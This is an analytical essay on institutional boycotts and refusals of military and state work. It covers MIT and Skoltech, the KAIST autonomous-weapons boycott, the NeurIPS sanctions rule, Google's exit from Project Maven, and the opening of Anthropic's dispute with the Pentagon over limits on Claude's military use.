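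The State Department accused Skoltech of having had a close relationship with Russia's defence sector for nearly a decade. Arms manufacturers had contributed to its endowment, and the department said their joint work with Skoltech included materials for tanks and aircraft wings. Skoltech's president, Alexander Kuleshov, denied that it had ever done military work. Reiter reports that Medvedev had ordered the companies to contribute. A source close to the Skolkovo administration told her the agreements were a formality, and a source at Skoltech said cooperation with the tank maker Uralvagonzavod consisted of a single hackathon. People close to Skoltech had an interest in playing down these ties, but the department published no details of any weapon that resulted from them. Crawley himself had signed the agreement with Uralvagonzavod in 2012, while MIT was Skoltech's main foreign partner.

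### Skoltech without its Western partners

T-invariant's *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force* (2026) traced 358 researchers who had worked at Skoltech in 2020 and 2021. T-invariant is a Russian-language publication about science. By 2026 they were in the following places:

| Affiliation in 2026 | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skoltech | 141 | 39% |
| A foreign institution | 121 | 34% |
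| Another Russian organisation | 63 | 18% |
| Both Skoltech and a foreign university | 6 | 2% |
| Unknown | 26 | 7% |
| Died | 1 | less than 1% |

Of the 51 foreigners in the group, 37 (73%) left Russia, compared with 84 of the 307 Russians (27%). These figures overstate what Skoltech lost because of the war and the sanctions, because the group included junior researchers on short appointments, many of whom would have moved within five years anyway. T-invariant also did not compare the group with researchers at a similar institute elsewhere.

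The people who told Reiter why they had left cited the invasion, the sanctions, the draft or the danger of being Ukrainian in Moscow. None mentioned MIT's departure. Those who stayed struggled mainly with supplies. When the mass spectrometer in one biology laboratory broke, nobody could repair it because the manufacturer had left Russia. By November 2022, 35 companies had stopped working with Skoltech. Its AI centre lost projects worth about $100,000 a year each when Bosch, Philips, Samsung and Huawei withdrew. Huawei's exit shows that Chinese companies do not always replace Western ones.

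The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology is roughly comparable to Skoltech. It was founded in the 1940s, independently of MIT, but the State Department sanctioned both institutes on the same day. It has also been losing researchers and foreign ties, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia's leading technical universities internationally* (2026). Skoltech would probably have declined similarly even if MIT had never been its partner.

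Skoltech has since replaced some of its partners. T-invariant counted 54 international agreements in 2021 and 31 in April 2026. Seventeen of the 31 were with Chinese universities and none were with Western ones. The old partners included the Technical University of Munich and the National University of Singapore. None of the 17 Chinese universities was in the top 100 of either of two major world rankings, although Skoltech's report *Creating future technology* also describes a joint centre with Nanjing University, one of China's best. Several of the new partnerships involve AI. For example, Skoltech and Qingdao University of Science and Technology have opened a joint laboratory for AI in industry.

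Skoltech remains active. Kuleshov wrote in his farewell letter that it had received 31,450 applications for 248 places in 2025, and that in December alone operators had installed more than 1,000 mobile base stations based on its designs. But it now answers more directly to the state. The head of VEB.RF, Russia's state development corporation, became chairman of its board in 2026. Skoltech's new strategy emphasises AI for engineering, and it has a leading role in a national drone programme. T-invariant believes that Skoltech did no real defence work before 2022 but will now have to, because it can justify its generous budget only by being useful to the state.

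If that is right, isolation helped push a largely civilian institute towards military work. The war would have pushed it the same way, since the Russian state now wants military technology from its universities whether or not they have foreign partners. In either case, the withdrawal of Western partners removed some people who might have objected. Skoltech's board once included Crawley and John Deutch, an MIT professor and former director of the CIA. After the first year of the war, six members remained, all from Russia.

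### Russian science and AI after the break

MIT was one of many institutions that cut ties with Russia. German institutions were the first to suspend theirs, in the same week as MIT, Science|Business reported. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutions. It kept its agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, so some of those scientists could still take part.

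Researchers outside Skoltech have also left Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, used researchers' public profiles to identify at least 2,500 who had left the country by early 2024. The true number is probably higher, because many scientists don't keep their profiles up to date.

Russian universities have meanwhile turned to China and India. A forum in Novosibirsk in 2026 set up an association of 31 joint Russian-Chinese institutes, according to NeMoskva (2026). HSE University in Moscow has about 20 agreements with Indian universities, some of them on AI. An agreement may produce little research, so publications are a better test. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), a study of how the war has reshaped research, cites tentative evidence of a shift in Russia's collaborations after one year, though that is too short a period to show much.

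Russia's AI developers, chiefly the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, have kept working but trail the American and Chinese leaders. Yandex built one version of its 2025 language model from Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Export controls on chips, emigration and the war's demands on the budget have held Russian developers back, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Limited access to chips is probably the largest obstacle to training a frontier model, because downloading Chinese models doesn't give Russian developers the hardware to train their own. Emigration may matter more for original research, which depends on a small number of people.

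MIT's departure can explain very little of this, because Skoltech is small and still trains people for both companies. Skoltech (2026) lists a master's programme on AI in robotics with Yandex and another on AI in finance with Sberbank.

### What MIT gave up, and when

The Skoltech money had paid for research at MIT as well as in Moscow. It let the materials scientist Yet-Ming Chiang and his students start work on low-carbon cement, in which they had no track record. It also revived the teaching of Russian at MIT after a 16-year gap and sent dozens of MIT students to Russia. MIT promised that students on the cancelled projects could finish their work, but it lost a regular connection to Russian science when few others remained.

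Many people at Skoltech opposed the war. Of roughly 600, 67 signed an open letter against it, and Kuleshov did not sign the Russian rectors' letter supporting it. As in South Africa, the academics with the most foreign contacts had the most to lose from a boycott, and many of them did not support the government. MIT's presence had been less useful for limiting military ties, since an MIT professor signed some of the agreements that the US government later condemned.

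Some institutions cut ties with Russian organisations but still took in Russian scientists. Durham University in England instead sent away visiting Skoltech students a couple of months after the invasion, and the John Innes Centre in Norwich gave them laboratory space. When the students returned to Russia that summer, they took whatever synthetic genes and antibodies they could buy. If Durham had wanted Russia to have fewer skilled biologists, offering the students jobs would have worked better. The United States took in 28 of Skoltech's former researchers, more than any other country, and Skoltech has to replace each of them.

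MIT could have withheld much more by refusing earlier. A person close to Skolkovo told Reiter that MIT should have left in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Skoltech was then three years old, and an MIT professor still ran it. By 2022 Skoltech had its own staff and courses, and MIT could not take back what it had taught. A university asked to help build an institution can slow it most at the start, when the university knows least about how the state will use the institution.

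## Boycotts at KAIST in 2018 and NeurIPS in 2026

MIT left Skoltech after 11 years, when it had little left to withhold. Foreign AI researchers announced a boycott over a military AI centre at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, only about two months after the centre opened. They got a public pledge from KAIST's president within hours. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS announced a rule against papers from organisations under US sanctions. It withdrew most of the rule four days later, after Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott.

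### Five days in April 2018

KAIST opened its Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence in February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, an arms manufacturer. Korean newspapers reported that the centre would help develop autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human control. Fortune (2018) cited local reports of plans to produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

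Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been asking about the centre's activities since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. He received no assurances, so he organised an open letter, published on 4 April. Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, reproduces the letter and its list of signatories. By the organisers' count, 56 researchers in 30 countries signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University in China. Only four signatories worked in the United States, and none worked in South Korea.

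The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". A single statement about one centre was enough to lift a threat that covered the whole university.

KAIST responded within hours, according to Verdict, a technology news site. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The Korea Times (2018) reported that he also wrote to the signatories. Walsh welcomed the reply but thought it left some questions unanswered, so he consulted the other signatories. By 9 April, the day a United Nations meeting on autonomous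 weapons began, they had accepted Shin's guarantees and called off the boycott.

The timing is fairly good evidence that the boycott threat produced KAIST's pledge, because a month of private enquiries had failed to get one. Press attention was also part of the pressure, since Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports that KAIST issued its denial after a reporter contacted it.

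### What KAIST gave up

It is less clear whether KAIST changed its plans. If the newspapers were right, it gave up part of them, but Shin maintained that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. If he was right, the researchers only got KAIST to state an existing policy in public, though a public promise is harder to abandon quietly.

The centre had four main projects: navigation for a large unmanned submarine, a command and decision system, an aviation training system, and software to recognise and track objects. KAIST listed the same four in its reply to the boycott, so it evidently did not think its pledge required it to drop any of them. An army that keeps a person in charge of every shot could use all four, but some could also go into a weapon that has nobody in charge. According to IFLScience, Walsh doubted that anyone could keep meaningful human control over an autonomous submarine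 on an underwater mission. The pledge did not define "meaningful human control", and the boycott's signatories accepted it without a right to inspect the centre like the one Microsoft had over AnyVision.

The pledge also applied only to KAIST, so Hanwha remained free to develop autonomous weapons with its own engineers or with another university. The signatories said the company already made a fully autonomous sentry robot, as well as cluster munitions, which an international convention bans. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its $380 billion sovereign wealth fund on ethical grounds in 2008, and ten years later the signatories still described Hanwha Systems as South Korea's leading arms company.

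The statements and press reports from April 2018 end with the pledge and do not show whether the centre later completed or cancelled its projects, or whether Hanwha's work on autonomous weapons slowed or moved to another partner. The dispute is therefore evidence that a boycott can change what a university promises, but not that this one delayed a weapon.

The boycott was too short to do KAIST much direct harm. Even if the signatories had supplied a tenth of its AI research and nobody had replaced them, KAIST would have lost half a day's output over the five days. It was probably more worried that a long boycott by some of the best-known people in the field could put off foreign visitors, co-authors and students. KAIST gave up little by making the promise, because it could keep the centre, the partnership with Hanwha and all four projects.

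If the signatories had demanded that KAIST close the centre, KAIST would have had more reason to wait and see how many of them kept to the boycott. The same letter would probably have had little effect on Hanwha, because an arms company's customers do not usually care whether foreign professors visit it.

### The NeurIPS rule

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS, a non-profit in California, published a handbook for authors with a new rule. The blog post *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) quotes the rule's original wording. According to the handbook, American law prohibited the foundation from providing "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. These services included peer review, editing and publishing, so NeurIPS could not accept papers from those institutions.

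The handbook identified the institutions by linking to a US Treasury search tool, which covers several lists with very different legal effects. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), whose assets Americans must freeze and with whom they may not do business. Another list names companies that the Treasury connects with China's military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but it only bars Americans from trading in their securities. Because the tool searches both lists, NeurIPS appeared to be banning authors whose papers it could legally publish.

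On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or serve as reviewers or area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference.

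Researchers elsewhere protested too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year. She thought the rule was unfair, though she had no tie to a listed institution and was not a citizen of a sanctioned country, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

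On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, accused the NeurIPS organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend the 2026 conference and redirected the funds to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for projects it funds. But CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly, according to its *Statement* (2026).

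NeurIPS apologised the same day and replaced the link. In a notice on its page for *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), it blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to exclude anyone it wasn't legally required to exclude.

If that explanation is right, the NeurIPS rule differed from the KAIST boycott, which was a moral refusal. NeurIPS had no stated objection to Huawei's conduct, and Huawei could not have been readmitted by promising to change it. The episode is better evidence of what happens when an institution excludes people it depends on.

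### What the law still required

Under its *Institutional Eligibility* policy, NeurIPS still enforces sanctions by refusing papers from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. But it does consider papers from organisations that the government classes as "Non-SDN", such as Huawei. This is roughly its position before the March rule, which expanded the restrictions, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

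Even the narrower duty depends on whether peer review counts as a prohibited service, which is legally unsettled. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek its permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so journals run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US professional body, could keep reviewing papers from Iran, Cuba and Sudan. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has ruled directly on peer review. In a 2024 settlement the Treasury accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences, but only under narrow conditions. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it had asked the government for an exemption.

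In 2019, after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers for it. The China Computer Federation reacted much as it would in 2026. The Commerce Department resolved the dispute by clarifying that its export rules did not treat peer review as a controlled service.

The IEEE and NeurIPS both went further than the law required and backed down soon after Chinese researchers objected. But the IEEE had an answer from the government, while NeurIPS relied on its own reading of sanctions law. If the Treasury took a stricter view, NeurIPS might have to widen its rule again, and a boycott could not release it from that legal duty.

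### Why NeurIPS depended on Chinese researchers

NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It relied on more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that institutions in mainland China supplied 12 to 15% of the accepted papers, which would be about 630 to 790 papers.

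That is probably too low, because China overtook the United States at the conference that year. Chinese institutions are also prominent at similar conferences. Tsinghua and Peking University led the world at ICML in July 2026, according to NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026). Many researchers at American universities and companies also trained in China. *The Economist* estimated from a sample that about half of the NeurIPS papers in 2025 had at least one author with a Chinese academic background.

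*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that losing reviewers would have hurt the conference more than losing papers. That depends on who took part in the boycott. If Chinese researchers had stopped submitting and reviewing in equal proportion, the other reviewers' workload would hardly have changed. If 15% of reviewers had refused to review but the number of papers had stayed the same, each remaining reviewer would have had about 18% more work.

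A long boycott would probably have damaged the conference's reputation more. Researchers want to publish at NeurIPS because so much of the best work in the field appears there. Without papers from Tsinghua, its largest contributor, the conference would have represented the field less completely, and other conferences could have narrowed its lead. Nobody on the foundation's board in 2025 came from a mainland Chinese institution, so Chinese researchers had little influence over its rules except by threatening to stay away.

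The boycott probably deserves only part of the credit for the reversal. NeurIPS posted a first, vague response on 26 March, after the China Computer Federation's appeal but before CAST's statement. By then it was also facing criticism from researchers in other countries. Above all, the foundation could easily drop that part of the rule because the law did not require it. It would have had good reason to correct the mistake even without a boycott, though it might not have done so within four days.

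In that respect the Chinese societies resembled the KAIST signatories. Each group asked an institution that cared about its academic standing for something it could easily grant. NeurIPS, by contrast, threatened to exclude companies from a country whose researchers it needed, and those researchers could refuse to work with it in return.

The original rule would probably not have slowed Huawei's AI work much even if NeurIPS had kept it, because a conference reviews research that is already done. Huawei would have lost some feedback, prestige and chances to recruit, but it would have kept its engineers and computers and could have published its papers elsewhere.

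### Chinese participation after the apology

The KAIST signatories resumed contact once they had the assurance they wanted, but CAST kept its measures in place after NeurIPS apologised. NeurIPS therefore got no reward for changing the rule. CAST may have wanted to discourage other conferences from adopting similar rules, or it may have seen a chance to promote Chinese conferences. The Wire China reported in April that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive.

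Some Chinese authors chose not to submit papers to NeurIPS in 2026. A scientist who had been an area chair at the conference told The Wire China that many of his peers had made this choice because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" in China and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided because his co-authors worked in different countries and companies and had different priorities.

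Nobody seems to have counted the 2026 papers by country yet, so the size of this effect is unknown. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite events in Paris and Atlanta from 9 December. It does not appear to have shrunk. NeurIPS (2026) reports receiving 477 workshop proposals, a significant increase on 2025, but that total covers all countries, so Chinese proposals could still have fallen.

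Chinese institutions are still represented in the programme. One of the tutorial chairs works at Peking University, and the 13 invited speakers include Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy. He is the first invited speaker at the main venue based at a university or research institute in mainland China, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会* (2026). His invitation shows that the break was not complete, but it is weak evidence of how many ordinary authors submitted papers, because the organisers chose him and had reason to repair relations with Chinese researchers.

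Chinese submissions to IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, hint that CAST's measures may have had a limited effect. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI in its rankings, but Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers as a result, and in 2026 they submitted more than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems did more to keep them from attending. However, a downgrade is milder than a boycott and carries less political risk for authors.

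CAST's rules are also narrower than some accounts suggest. They cover only travel money and applications for projects that CAST funds, though *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* warns that CAST's decision could affect promotions and institutional rankings. A Chinese university can still give its staff credit for a NeurIPS paper.

In the longer term, the dispute may change where Chinese researchers choose to build their reputations. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, wrote afterwards that Chinese researchers could not always tie their destiny to "rules formulated by others". If Chinese conferences become as prestigious as NeurIPS, authors from sanctioned companies will have somewhere to publish that American law does not govern, and exclusion from NeurIPS will matter less to them.

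## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In June 2018, two months after KAIST made its pledge, Google gave in to a staff protest and announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone video. Journalists have followed Maven much more closely than KAIST's military centre, so the work Google gave up can be traced from one supplier to the next, as far as the war with Iran in 2026.

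### What Google supplied

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than the military's analysts could watch. In April that year Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven to have software review some of the footage. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project day to day. The software used computer vision to mark and label objects such as people and vehicles in each frame.

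Cukor wanted Google's best researchers but did not get them. The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, never replied to him, and that he made no headway with Google Brain, another research group. He got Google Cloud instead, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers. Google Cloud began work on algorithms to find objects in drone video, and on an interface that Cukor imagined as a kind of Google Earth for war. An officer would see the detected objects as dots on a digital map and click on one to get its coordinates.

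Microsoft and Amazon supplied algorithms for Maven too, so the Pentagon never depended on Google alone. Google told its staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

The first version of the software was poor. Cukor's team sent it to Somalia in 2017, where its labels flickered on and off and special forces soon disconnected it. It later spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book on the project.

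### The protest

Google's staff and the public learned about the contract in March 2018. Many engineers feared that the military would use the software to pick out people to kill. Roughly 4,000 employees, according to The Next Web, signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and give up "warfare technology" altogether. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

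The Pentagon said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concluded from her interviews that its founders had intended it for targeting from the start, so the engineers were right about where the project was heading.

Besides slowing the Pentagon, the employees wanted to keep Google out of warfare. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, said in AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* that if Google had helped with drone warfare without any dissent from its staff, "we would have crossed a significant line". For employees who mainly had this second aim, the protest succeeded as soon as Google left the project, regardless of who did the work afterwards.

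### Who took over the work

Google's algorithms supported American forces in Afghanistan until the contract ended, nine months after the company announced its withdrawal. A start-up called Xnor.ai then maintained the same algorithms, as Manson told The Wire China.

Google also helped with the handover. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, said that an unnamed technology company would take over Google's work on Maven. The company would run some of that work on Google's ordinary cloud service, and Google's internal ethics review had approved this. Google may have kept earning some money from Maven after leaving the project.

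Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020, for about $200 million according to GeekWire, and ended the startup's work on Project Maven. Wingfield and Gold note in *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition* that Apple had shown less interest in military contracts than its rivals. The Pentagon lost Xnor.ai's algorithms about a year after Google's contract ended.

The interface went to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software Cukor had used in Afghanistan. Cukor approached Palantir in 2018, once it was clear that Google would not renew. Palantir was working on Maven before Google's contract ran out, although AI News (2019) described it as picking up the contract that Google had dropped. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data rather than build a screen to display it. It then developed a pilot over about six months, in competition with other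 companies, and the pilot became the Maven Smart System.

Palantir needed the work far more than Google did. Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Google's withdrawal therefore helped strengthen a supplier that wanted to do more military work, much as Microsoft's exit may have pushed AnyVision's military business towards Rafael.

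### From a trial to a standard system

The Maven Smart System now combines drone video with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and many other sources. An officer can use the same program to select a target that the software has detected, compare the weapons available nearby and order a strike. The Pentagon's AI chief says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

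The war in Ukraine gave it its first big test. From 2022 an American army corps used it to find possible targets for the Ukrainians, and passed on 267 of them on its busiest day. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract that extended the system to thousands of users. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives figures for 2025, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, has the most recent count of users:

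| Date | Reach of Maven |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Algorithms in use at more than 60 sites |
| May 2024 | Contract to cover thousands of users at five military commands |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 users; ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract passes $1 billion |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users |

The number of users thus grew about fivefold in the last 16 months. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the system become a programme of record, which gives it a stable place in the defence budget. By then every regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion in 2027 for the Maven Smart System and a related platform. The system has also spread to allies. NATO bought a version in 2025, and *Poland is bringing Palantir into every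 military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a $300 million contract with Poland.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Manson cautions that AI may not explain these numbers, because a well-armed air force with a long list of known targets could hit many of them without it. But American commanders say AI has cut some steps from hours or days to seconds.

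### Did Google's exit delay Maven?

The most serious claim of delay came from a member of the Maven team, who wrote on LinkedIn that the victims of a drone strike in Kabul would have lived if nobody had delayed the effort to put AI on drone video. He blamed Google's resistance. The strike, on 29 August 2021 during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians. Seven of the ten dead were children, according to Coffee or Die, an American military magazine. Maven played no part in the strike. An opinion article in The Star, *Google's decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018), had already called Google's withdrawal a defeat for the cause of limiting civilian casualties.

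The claim about Kabul is true only if Google's exit kept the software off those drones and the software was good enough to change the decision to fire. The first condition is doubtful because Google's algorithms were still in use on Maven until early 2020. If losing them left a gap in 2021, Apple caused it, though Apple would not have been in that position if Google had stayed.

The second condition is doubtful too. As many as six drones had followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours, according to Geographical Imaginations (2023), so the Americans had enough video and enough people to watch it. They saw the car clearly but were wrong about who was driving it. Software that correctly labelled the car "vehicle" and Ahmadi "person" would not have corrected that mistake. It might have spotted a child near the car in time, but there is no evidence that it would have.

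The military's use of AI has not prevented all civilian deaths. In 2024 an American official said for the first time that Maven had helped find the targets of particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that these strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. One death cannot show whether Maven makes strikes safer or more dangerous on average. More accurate targeting could save civilians in each strike, but faster targeting could lead to many more strikes.

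The evidence for a smaller delay is better. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback, and Cukor had to find someone else to build his interface. But Google had worked on Maven for well under a year when it announced its exit. Even if Palantir started from nothing, the exit delayed the interface by less than a year, provided Palantir worked as fast as Google would have. Palantir may well have worked faster, since it had more to gain. If so, the replacement share for the interface eventually rose above 1.

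At first, work on the algorithms was not delayed even that long, because Xnor.ai took it over. It is not known how long the Pentagon needed to make up for Apple's decision.

Maven also had problems that Google's departure did not cause. Some military units did not want it, and their older computers could not easily run it. Volunteers from the armed forces labelled the training images badly, and some scrawled swear words on them. The algorithms learned mostly from desert footage, and their accuracy fell to 30% or less in the Philippines, where the background was green. In 2022 they failed to recognise tanks in the Ukrainian snow until the team collected new satellite images and retrained the algorithms.

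Google's engineers might have solved some of these problems sooner, especially if Cukor had got the people he wanted from DeepMind, but they would also have needed the new images. It therefore seems plausible that Google's withdrawal delayed Maven by some months, but not by years.

### Whether Google would have been more careful

Palantir is a more enthusiastic military supplier than Google was. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, talks about killing in a way that even Cukor, who admires him, has called unfortunate. The program Palantir built does much more than label video. Manson found that people had a part in six steps of one army unit's targeting process, and that Maven was helping computers take over three of them. One officer described approving the software's suggestions in quick succession.

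Google would not necessarily have stopped any of this by staying. It published principles in June 2018, in response to the protest, that ruled out AI for weapons. A company that kept to them could hardly have built a program for ordering strikes, but if Google had overruled its staff and stayed, it might never have adopted them, and objecting would have put $250 million a year at risk.

Google would also have struggled to enforce any limits. Manson says no company can see everything the military does with its tools on classified networks. The Pentagon decides how thoroughly to check a target, and its policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. A careful supplier could have refused to build certain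 features or complained about these cuts, but it could not have reversed them.

Much of the relevant evidence is secret. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Palantir was probably less restrained than the Google of 2019 would have been, but public information is not enough to tell whether this changed how the military used Maven. By 2026 Google had accepted most of what its staff had objected to.

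### Google's return to military work

Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. They allowed other work for the military, and Google never stopped looking for it. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. That July the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies to develop AI agents.

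*Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. He thought the terms were weaker than those in OpenAI's contract, though OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

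Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement when news of it leaked. The number later reached about 1,000, a quarter as many as in 2018. Google went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff now have less influence, partly because layoffs have made them more cautious and managers hope that AI will replace some engineers. After 2018, Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise.

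But Google still turned down some work. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google submitted one of the successful entries but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google officially cited a lack of resources, although records seen by reporters show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that a spokesperson said Google wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective". Google may have had both practical and ethical reasons for withdrawing.

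The withdrawal probably did little to slow the drone project, because OpenAI, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI had also advanced in the contest. Google gave no ethical reason and the news took more than two months to come out, so its decision could not encourage other companies to refuse.

### A norm that lasted under seven years

The protesters can fairly claim to have changed Google. Its pledge lasted from June 2018 to February 2025, and Nolan reports that the protest left the company wary of defence projects in general. Executives had expected Maven to bring in a lot of money, so Google would probably have done much more military work in those years without the protest.

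The norm did not spread far, though. Microsoft and Amazon kept working on Maven. Apple did not, but it had never been keen on military contracts, so the protest may have had nothing to do with its decision. To avoid revolts of their own, other companies set up separate divisions for government work and staffed them with veterans, so that employees who objected could work on something else. The military and Congress also pressed technology companies to see defence work as a patriotic duty, especially as relations with China worsened.

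Companies' refusals have also narrowed. In 2018 Google's staff objected to the company taking any part in warfare. The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude in Maven and decided in 2026 to replace it. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, points out in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Anthropic was willing to support lethal operations and objected only to fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

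The Pentagon argues that it learns from such refusals not to rely on reluctant suppliers. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in 2026 that it would "never again" depend on a single company's model. But he was talking about Anthropic, eight years after the revolt at Google. The Pentagon evidently hadn't learned this lesson in 2018, since it later let one company become the only supplier of language models for its classified version of Maven. In 2018 it looked for a more willing supplier rather than several, and it now depends heavily on Palantir. Bateman worries that a company in that position could raise its prices or stop innovating.

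The Pentagon has since added more suppliers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on its general AI portal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). If Google's staff forced it to withdraw again, the Pentagon could switch many users to another model on the same portal, and would probably lose less time than in 2018.

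## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Google left Project Maven by letting a contract run out. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, by contrast wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon in 2026, but it would not drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon then ended the relationship and declared Anthropic a security risk.

### Two limits on paper

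American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. The military got its own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025, and that July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

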